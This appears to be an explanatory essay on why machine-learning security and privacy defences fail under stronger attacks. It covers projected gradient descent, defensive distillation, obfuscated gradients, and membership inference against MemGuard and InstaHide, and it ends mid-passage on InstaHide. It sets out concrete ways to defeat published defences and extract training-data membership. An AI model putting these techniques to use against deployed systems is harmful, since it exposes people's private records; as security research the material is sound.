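# Why defences in machine learning security and privacy so often fail under stronger attacks

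## What a defence claims and how an attack tests it

Machine learning models learn a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Spam filters learn from sorted mail, image classifiers from labelled photographs, and chatbots from much of the text on the internet. Two kinds of attack on these models matter here. An attacker can alter an input so that the model gets it wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter. An attacker can also probe a trained model for information about its training data, such as whether a medical model was trained on a certain patient's records. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt to give the field a common vocabulary, classed the first as an attack on integrity and the second as an attack on confidentiality.

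An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers demonstrated such inputs against simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. A defence is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to stop a stated kind of attack. Researchers have published hundreds of defences since, but the record is poor. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a history of defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and published, and that stronger attacks then broke.

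### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Any claim of security rests on a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false. No classifier can withstand an attacker without limits, who could overwrite the model's parameters or replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

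An attacker may want the model to make any mistake or a specific one. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and has no use for the opposite error.

The attacker's knowledge varies more. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and its parameters (the numbers set during training). In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Many cases lie in between, and few real attackers have white-box access. According to NIST, the reason to assume it anyway is to test a system against the worst case. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one. Withstanding every black-box attack does not show that a defence would withstand a white-box one.

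In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows the method, so long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, where the designer of a defence must assume that the attacker knows how it works. A defence may still rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for every input meets both conditions, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output fails the second, because anyone who can guess what an output would have been without the list can subtract that guess from the actual output to recover the list.

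Research on images has a conventional limit on what the attacker may change. A digital colour image stores red, green and blue values for each pixel, each from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower every value by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, which is about 3% of the full range. A person often cannot see the difference. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, which makes 3,072 numbers.

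Real attackers are not expected to obey this rule. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited but defend it because it is exact and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing is a weaker result, since a model can withstand tiny pixel changes and still misclassify a rotated image. The rule also applies to anyone testing the defence. If its designers claimed security only against changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses another kind of change may be useful research, but it does not refute their claim.

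### One counterexample is enough

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $B(x)$ the set of altered versions of $x$ that the threat model allows. The defence claims that $f(x') = y$ for *every* $x'$ in $B(x)$. An attacker can refute the claim for that image by finding one $x'$ in $B(x)$ that $f$ misclassifies.

Confirming the claim is harder, because there are too many images to try. Each of the 3,072 values can take 17 settings, from 8 below the original to 8 above, so $B(x)$ holds up to $17^{3072}$ images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. A failed attack therefore doesn't show whether there was nothing to find or the search was poor. Random testing hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately can go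 straight to one.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no allowed alteration produces a wrong answer. Researchers measure the share for which their own attacks found no such alteration, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Suppose a tester takes 100 images, and an attack fools the model on 40 of them. Robust accuracy is at most 60%. The other 60 are images on which nobody has fooled the model yet. Now a second attack succeeds on only 25 images, which looks like a worse attack, but 10 of the 25 had survived the first. Fifty images have now fallen and the ceiling drops to 50%. A third attack that fails everywhere leaves it at 50%. More attacks can lower the figure or leave it alone, and none can raise it. (This is why Carlini and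 colleagues want testers to count image by image, and not to compare one attack's average with another's.)

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no attack within the stated limit can succeed. If proofs covered 30 of the 100 images, the true robust accuracy would be between 30% and 50%.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way for an attacker to search such a large set is to adapt the method used to train models. A model's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Both use the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each adjustable number changes.

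Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the usual form of this attack. Starting from a random point near the original image, it repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $x_t$ the altered image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ the step size. The symbol $\nabla_x L$ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, and sgn keeps only its sign, so that every value moves by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. $\Pi_{B(x)}$ is the projection: wherever a step has left the allowed set, it moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. Take a pixel value that began at 100 and may range from 92 to 108. It now stands at 107, the gradient is positive and the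 step size is 2. The step takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" is an odd name. It comes from treating the climb as a descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

Mądry and colleagues also measured how the ceiling on a defence's accuracy falls as attacks get stronger. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, a defence known as adversarial training, and then tested it against increasingly strong attacks that could change each value in an image by at most 8.

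| Attack on the same network | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained version of the network | 86.0% |
| 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy of the defended network | 64.2% |
| 1 large step, white-box | 56.1% |
| 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. A researcher who stopped at the second row would have reported an almost perfect defence, and one who stopped at the fourth would have overstated its robustness by about ten points. Even 45.8% is only the lowest figure these attacks reached, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

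There was some reason to think it was close to the truth. For several test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. That evidence is good for networks like theirs, but it doesn't apply to a defence that makes the gradient useless while leaving adversarial examples in place. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence and changed to counter it.

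Even when the attack is strong, robust accuracy has another weakness, which is that it averages over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Privacy researchers had met the same problem some years earlier.

### Membership inference

The basic attack on the privacy of training data is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker sees the record, can query the model, and must say whether the record came from the training set.

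Nearly all such attacks have the same shape. The attacker computes a score for the record and answers "member" if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The simplest score uses the loss. Training pushes down the loss on the training records, so a record on which the model does unusually well is more likely to be one of them:

$$\text{answer "member" if } -\ell(f(x), y) > \tau$$

The effect is strongest in a model that has overfitted, meaning it does much better on its training data than on new data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) showed that overfitting alone is enough to expose a model to membership inference.

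Moving the threshold to raise the true positive rate also raises the false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of members the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, which is a serious breach for the people it identifies. The other is right 50.05% of the time on everybody, which makes it practically useless.

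Their real example is the loss attack above, run on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time, worse than random guessing, on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident that it had found members. With a threshold strict enough to hold the false positive rate to 0.1%, it found no members. A designer who had tested a privacy defence with this attack at that threshold would have seen no leak, whether or not one existed. The same asymmetry applies here as with images, because a better score may find members where this one found none.

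### Differential privacy

For privacy, unlike most of image robustness, there is a widely used definition that covers every attack at once. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training process outputs. Let $M$ be a training process that involves some randomness, and let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. In the form given by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

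$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. The term $\delta$ is a small probability with which the guarantee may fail, preferably less than one divided by the number of records. Papers on image robustness use epsilon for an unrelated quantity, the size of the permitted pixel change.

The definition limits how well membership inference can work, and the strength of that limit depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the set of trained models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" about a certain record. The left-hand probability is then the attacker's true positive rate, and the right-hand probability is the false positive rate, so the inequality caps the first in terms of the second. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% can reach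 a true positive rate of at most about 0.27% with any attack. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound at the same false positive rate is nearly 300%, which is no limit at all.

DP-SGD is the standard way to train a neural network with such a guarantee. Ordinary training, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Abadi and colleagues compute each example's gradient separately, shrink any that is longer than a fixed bound $C$ to length $C$, average them, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and then take the step. The bound limits what any one record can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. The privacy loss is added up over all the steps. For 10,000 steps on random samples of 1% of the data, with the noise scale at 4 and $\delta$ at 0.00001, their accounting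 method proves an epsilon of about 1.26, where the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same procedure. The better proof lowers the known upper bound on leakage without making the training more private, much as a better attack lowers the known upper bound on robust accuracy without changing the model. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training method and the finished parameters and controls every other record, which is an extreme application of Kerckhoffs's principle. According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), the noise often reduces the model's accuracy significantly, and results depend heavily on the choice of bound and noise level.

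### Why defences fail: six explanations

Most defences have no such proof, and researchers disagree about why so many fail. Their explanations are compatible but imply different remedies.

- **Weak tests.** The designers ran attacks that suited other defences and took the failure of those attacks for security.
- **Research practice.** The way researchers write, review and build on papers lets poorly tested defences through.
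- **A hard problem.** Better testing only exposes the difficulty, because robustness itself may be out of reach of current networks, for which Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason.
- **Missing guarantees.** Widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that NIST finds in much of modern cryptography, and without a proof any defence is open to the next attack.
- **Overstated attacks.** Researchers grant their attackers knowledge and access that real ones seldom have, so that some of the reported failures matter little in practice.
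- **Undefined goals.** With language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue, nobody can state formally what counts as a harmful answer, and so nobody can say exactly what a defence has to prevent.

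## The view that defences fail because they were tested with weak attacks

Weak testing is the best documented of the six explanations. Between 2016 and 2020, a small group of researchers, including Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Anish Athalye and Florian Tramèr, re-tested more than thirty published defences, nearly all for image classifiers, and recorded what the original tests had missed. Many of their diagnoses show exactly why a test gave the wrong answer, so they are still useful even though the networks of those years were small and the attacks are now old.

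### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, which researchers call a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) based a defence on this in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities for every training image. Then they trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature, and used it at temperature 1. A badly written 7 might be labelled "60% seven, 40% one". They expected such soft labels to keep the second network from fitting single examples too tightly,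 making it less sensitive to small changes.

With the defence in place, the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%.

If the logits of two classes differ by 3, the softmax at temperature 1 gives the leading class a probability of 95%. To produce the same 95% at temperature 100, the network has to learn a gap of 300, because the softmax divides the logits by 100. When the designers set the temperature back to 1, the gap is still 300, and the other class gets a probability of about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold a positive value smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores exactly 0 for that class and exactly 1 for the leading one.

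The gradient disappears at the same moment. With two classes, the leading probability $p$ changes with the gap at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.045 at a gap of 3. At a gap of 300, the computer stores this rate as 0, so the gradient no longer shows an attacker how to change the pixels. But the gap still changes with the pixels, roughly a hundred times as fast as in an ordinary network, so an attacker who uses the logits and skips the softmax can still find a change that switches the predicted class.

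The gradients reported in the original paper were a clue to the defence's weakness. At temperature 100, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence by making small changes to the attack used in its original test. They divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, used the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack's success rate on MNIST rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for distilled networks and did not consider the comparison entirely fair.

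That same month Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The method's inventors had designed it for speed, and it was a poor test of robustness. In August Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a much stronger attack, which searches for a small change to the image that lowers

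$$\max\big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

Here $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ sets how far its logit must exceed every other logit. The formula contains no softmax, so nothing rounds to zero. The attack found an adversarial example for every image tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks.

Their best evidence came from training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the size of the change the new attack had to make to an input had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail more often without making the networks harder to fool.

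An earlier attack had also used the logits, but it failed because it gave as much weight to changes in the scores of very unlikely classes as to changes in the scores of the leading ones. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why dividing the logits by the temperature made other attacks work but did not help the fast gradient sign method. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) conceded that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a revised version.

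### Ten detectors

By 2017, many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The weakest did not know there was a detector. The second knew how the defender had trained the detector and could train a copy on other data. The strongest knew the detector and all its parameters.

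Because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples produced by two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. When they tailored the attack to each detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

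One detector failed because it relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset, not a property of neural networks. It looked for a statistical pattern that adversarial examples showed and natural images did not. Carlini and Wagner traced the pattern to the border of the images, where MNIST pixels are nearly always 0 and ordinary attacks gave them small positive values. An attacker who knew this could avoid the pattern by leaving the border unchanged. The pattern was absent on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

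The hardest detector to beat used randomness. It ran each image through the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. The first attack tailored to it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A designer who stopped there could have truthfully reported that the defence withstood an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner found that no single setting of their attack suited a function whose values varied so widely. They instead tried to fool many fixed copies of the randomised network at once, and 98% of attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to change images about five times as much as for an undefended network, though the changes were still invisible. They called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

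They had included the ignorant attacker only to show how little some detectors achieved. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues regretted not making that explicit and discouraged other researchers from citing the study to justify such tests.

### Obfuscated gradients and how to get around them

Distillation was one case of a common fault. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls gradients obfuscated when a defence's design makes them missing, random or useless to an attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist. The paper distinguishes shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

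Shattered gradients occur when a step in the defence has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the classifier, in the hope of removing small changes. Values of 106 and 107 both become 96, so the gradient is zero. But an attacker who is allowed to raise the value by up to 8 can still turn 106 into 113, which rounds to 128, a large change that the gradient doesn't reveal.

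The remedy is to put a smooth stand-in where the rounding was, for part of the calculation only. Athalye and colleagues call it backward pass differentiable approximation:

1. Run the image through the complete defence, with the real rounding, and record the output. This is the forward pass.
2. Work back from the output to the pixels to find the gradient, but treat the rounding step as if it had returned its input unchanged. That stand-in has a slope of 1, so the classifier's gradient reaches the pixels. This is the backward pass.
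3. Move the image a small step in the direction found, and repeat.

Each step is slightly wrong because the rounded image only resembles the original, so the attack usually needs more steps than it would against an ordinary network. The attack must keep the real rounding in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for the rounding in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

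They used the method on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so they replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass. The designers had reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone with pixel changes of up to 8/255, and the new attack reduced it to 0%.

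Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each image. A gradient from a single run describes one version of the network, and the next run will use another. Let $t$ be the defence's random choice and $f(t(x))$ the output it leads to. The attacker needs the gradient of the average output, which is the same as the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

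The attacker therefore draws $k$ random choices before each step, computes the gradient under each, and moves the image along the average. This is called expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% against a defence that switches off units at random. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack.

Another randomised defence resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers considered an attack over many random patterns but dismissed it as "computationally *impossible*". Their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero by averaging the gradients, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

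Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, using each output as the next input. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through so many layers. An attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of a variable that avoids the loop, or replace the whole loop with an approximation on the backward pass. The approximation worked on PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean each image before it is classified. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy and thought an attack on the full system impractical, but measured accuracy fell to 9%.

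To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. None came with proofs, and all claimed security against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of these completely and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which resembles PixelDefend, succeeding against it 45% of the time. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

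### Thirteen defences whose designers knew better

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the three leading machine learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and broke all of them. Three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit analysis of an adaptive attack. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported on every one they picked. They sent their findings to the designers, and all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

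One of the thirteen, Ensemble Diversity, combines several networks and trains them to differ in their runner-up answers, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. The designers tested it against many attacks, but three of these were nearly the same method and ran for only ten small steps each. They reported 48% accuracy against pixel changes of up to 1% of the full range. Tramèr and colleagues started with the designers' code and tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, so most of the fall came from letting a standard attack run until it finished. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack on the images still classified correctly lowered it to 0%.

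The detector proposed in The Odds are Odd failed for a subtler reason. It adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change, on the theory that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than natural images. The Odds are Odd reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's measurement into two parts. The first is large when noise easily flips the prediction, as it does for images near the boundary between two classes. The second is large when the predicted class leads by an unusual margin. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops at the boundary, so the first part detects it. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss long after the prediction has changed, so the second part detects it.

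The designers had tried an adaptive attack that rightly averaged gradients over the noise but had the wrong goal. It made the prediction steady under noise but left the margin suspiciously large. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal to making the image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector then caught only 17% of attacks. When they added the averaging over noise, the detector caught none.

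Tramèr and colleagues at first expected to fail against a third defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. An ordinary classifier names a class, and a separate detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But the defence uses only the detector for the class the classifier names. If the classifier takes a cat for a dog, raising the truck detector's score uses up the permitted change to the image without helping the attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, steered both the classifier and that class's detector towards it, and kept the best result over all nine. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, at a setting where the detectors wrongly rejected 5% of natural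 images.

Tramèr and colleagues used only known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. They also found that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This conclusion is relevant to the standard attack suites that other researchers have built.

### Warning signs

A reader can often tell that a test is faulty without building a better attack. Athalye and colleagues listed the first five signs below in 2018. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues turned them into checks and added others, including the last two.

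| Sign | Why it points to a faulty test |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Many small steps should find at least as much as one large one, so the longer search is probably stuck. |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows more, so the gradients are probably misleading. |
| An attack without limits fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole image, so only a bad search can fail. |
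| Random noise fools the model where a gradient attack does not | A directed search should do better than luck. |
| A larger permitted change brings no more success | The larger set of images includes the smaller one and should hold many more adversarial examples. |
| Doubling the number of steps brings more success | The attack had not finished when the tester stopped it. |
| An adaptive attack does no better than an ordinary one | The attack makes no real use of what the attacker knows about the defence. |

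In most of these cases, an attacker with more freedom, information or time does worse than one with less, which cannot happen if both have searched well for attacks.

Some papers whose defences were later broken had already published results suggesting that their attacks were too weak. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, for a version combined with adversarial training, but 67% under a black-box attack that reused adversarial examples from another network, even though a white-box attacker has more information. Another defence, which combines many networks using an error-correcting code, still had nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half the full range. Such an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, which leaves a ten-class classifier able to get only about one in ten right. The paper cited the drop in accuracy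 under larger changes as proof that the defence did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. When they bypassed it and strengthened the attack in other ways, accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 fell from a reported 57% to below 5%.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues warned that their list was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence might satisfy all of it. Researchers nonetheless began to treat the first five signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this trend in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, arguing that the signs do not cover every case of obfuscation and so cannot settle whether a defence depends on it. The Odds are Odd had already shown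 the danger, because Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in its results.

### Would better tests have given better defences?

When a stronger attack breaks a defence, the original test was weak almost by definition. Even a large number of such cases cannot show that a better test would have led to a working defence, because the designers might only have learned sooner that their idea did not work.

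Cascade adversarial training, one of the nine defences of 2018, shows that a carefully tested defence can still be weak. The method trains a network partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier one. Its designers ran a strong attack on it and reported 16% accuracy, with a permitted change of only about half the usual size. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claim. Ordinary adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues practised it, kept more than 70% accuracy at the same limit.

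Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the thirteen defences they broke gave no improvement over the same model without the defence. If the defences had provided real robustness that was merely exaggerated, much of it should have survived the stronger attacks. Mixup inference, for example, blends each image with others before classifying it. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 43.9%. The underlying network, which already had adversarial training, scored 42.5% without the blending.

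Weak attacks do make defences worse in one case, adversarial training, because a network trained on a weak attack learns to withstand only a weak attack. Under stronger attacks, the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, while the same training without the encoding kept about 50%. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, which deliberately destroys the gradient, fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16% even with adversarial training. In both cases the defence weakened the attack used to train the network. A better training attack would have helped, but at most it would have repaired this damage, and the designers could have had the same benefit by using adversarial training alone.

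Tramèr and colleagues were careful not to call the ideas worthless, and one defence, ME-Net, did retain some robustness. It deletes pixels at random, reconstructs the image and then classifies it. When they attacked its classifier alone, without the reconstruction step, they could not push accuracy below 10%, which they thought remarkable for a network that had never trained on adversarial examples. But ME-Net combined with adversarial training had 32% accuracy under attack, compared with more than 40% for adversarial training alone.

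By 2020, designers were testing their defences far more seriously than in 2017, but the method to beat was still adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues had published in 2017. Although weak tests explain why so many papers claimed to have beaten it, they don't explain why so few of their ideas added anything to it in three years.

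## The same argument applied to privacy defences

Defences meant to keep training data private have a similar history. Differential privacy limits every attack, but training with it usually reduces accuracy, so many researchers have proposed methods that lose less accuracy but have no proof of privacy. They test these methods with membership inference, and several of the tests repeated mistakes made in testing defences for image classifiers. The privacy tests also had a separate fault, because they measured the average person's exposure and did not show the exposure of the people most at risk.

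### Disguised confidence scores

A classifier usually returns a confidence score for every class. Most early membership attacks relied on these scores, because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. MemGuard, a defence from 2019, leaves the trained model unchanged and adds noise to each list of scores before anyone sees it. It uses the smallest noise that makes a simulated attacker's guess about membership fifty-fifty without changing which class has the highest score. MemGuard's designers reported that even the best of their attacks on defended models was right only about half the time, no better than random guessing.

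Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, repeated the test on a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records. The designers had reported an attack accuracy of 50.3%, but Song and Mittal reached 74.2%. On a model trained on location check-ins, the accuracy rose from 50.1% to 69.1%.

The attack that reached 74.2% does not use the scores. It labels a record a member whenever the model predicts the correct class. The Texas model correctly classified 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of new ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the attack therefore correctly labels 99.95% of members and 48.23% of non-members, an average of 74.1%, which is very close to the measured figure. MemGuard never changes the predicted class, so it cannot affect this attack.

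The reported 50% was a warning sign. Anyone who sees all the scores also sees which is highest, so an attacker with the scores should never do worse than one with only the predicted class. Song and Mittal traced the error to the six neural networks that the designers had trained as attackers. Four did not account for the defence, and the other two allowed for noise in general but not for the particular noise MemGuard adds. An attacker with full knowledge would run MemGuard on their own models and learn what members' scores look like with the noise added. MemGuard still lowered the best attack accuracy from 81.1% to 69.1% on the location data and from 79.4% to 74.2% on the hospital data.

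Checking for the correct class is a crude attack because it cannot separate members from the non-members that the model also gets right. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted more information from the same labels. They expected training records to lie further from the boundary between classes, so that it would take more distortion of the input to change the model's answer. In one version of the attack, they submitted thousands of noisy copies of a record and measured how often the label stayed correct. The more often it did, the more likely the record was to be a member.

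| Training data | Attack on scores, no defence | Attack on scores, MemGuard | Attack on labels only, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location check-ins | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

The models had trained on 10,000 records or fewer and had overfitted badly, which made every attack easier, so the comparison between columns matters more than the percentages. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence confidence masking, by analogy with gradient masking in image classifiers. In both cases the defence blocks only the usual attack and leaves the weakness in place.

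Adversarial regularisation, a defence from 2018, trains the model alongside a simulated attacker and penalises the model when the attacker succeeds. Its designers reported 51.6% attack accuracy on a model of shopping records, but Song and Mittal measured 59.5%. They also trained an ordinary model, stopping early when it was about as accurate as the defended one, and measured 59.2% attack accuracy against it. The defence had provided some privacy, but no more than stopping early did.

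### InstaHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, tried to hide the training images themselves. Their method was supposed to let hospitals, for example, pool scans for training without showing them to one another. The strongest version encodes a private image as follows:

1. Blend it with one other private image and four images from a large public collection, using random weights that add up to 1.
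2. Scale the pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and flip the sign of each at random.
3. Blend the labels of the two private images with the same weights they had in the picture.

The result looks like coloured static. A model trained only on these encodings, with a fresh set for each pass through the data, loses little accuracy.

The sign flips provide no protection. A value of −0.3 becomes 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, so the flip removes only the sign. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) points out that publishing the absolute values would have revealed exactly as much. A cat in a photograph is still recognisable from the absolute values.

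The blending was harder to undo. The designers had issued a public challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. Each encoding contained two private images, so each image appeared in about 100 encodings. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge in three stages. They first took absolute values. Then they trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings shared a private image. It was 91% accurate, and they used its outputs to sort the encodings into 100 groups, one for each original.

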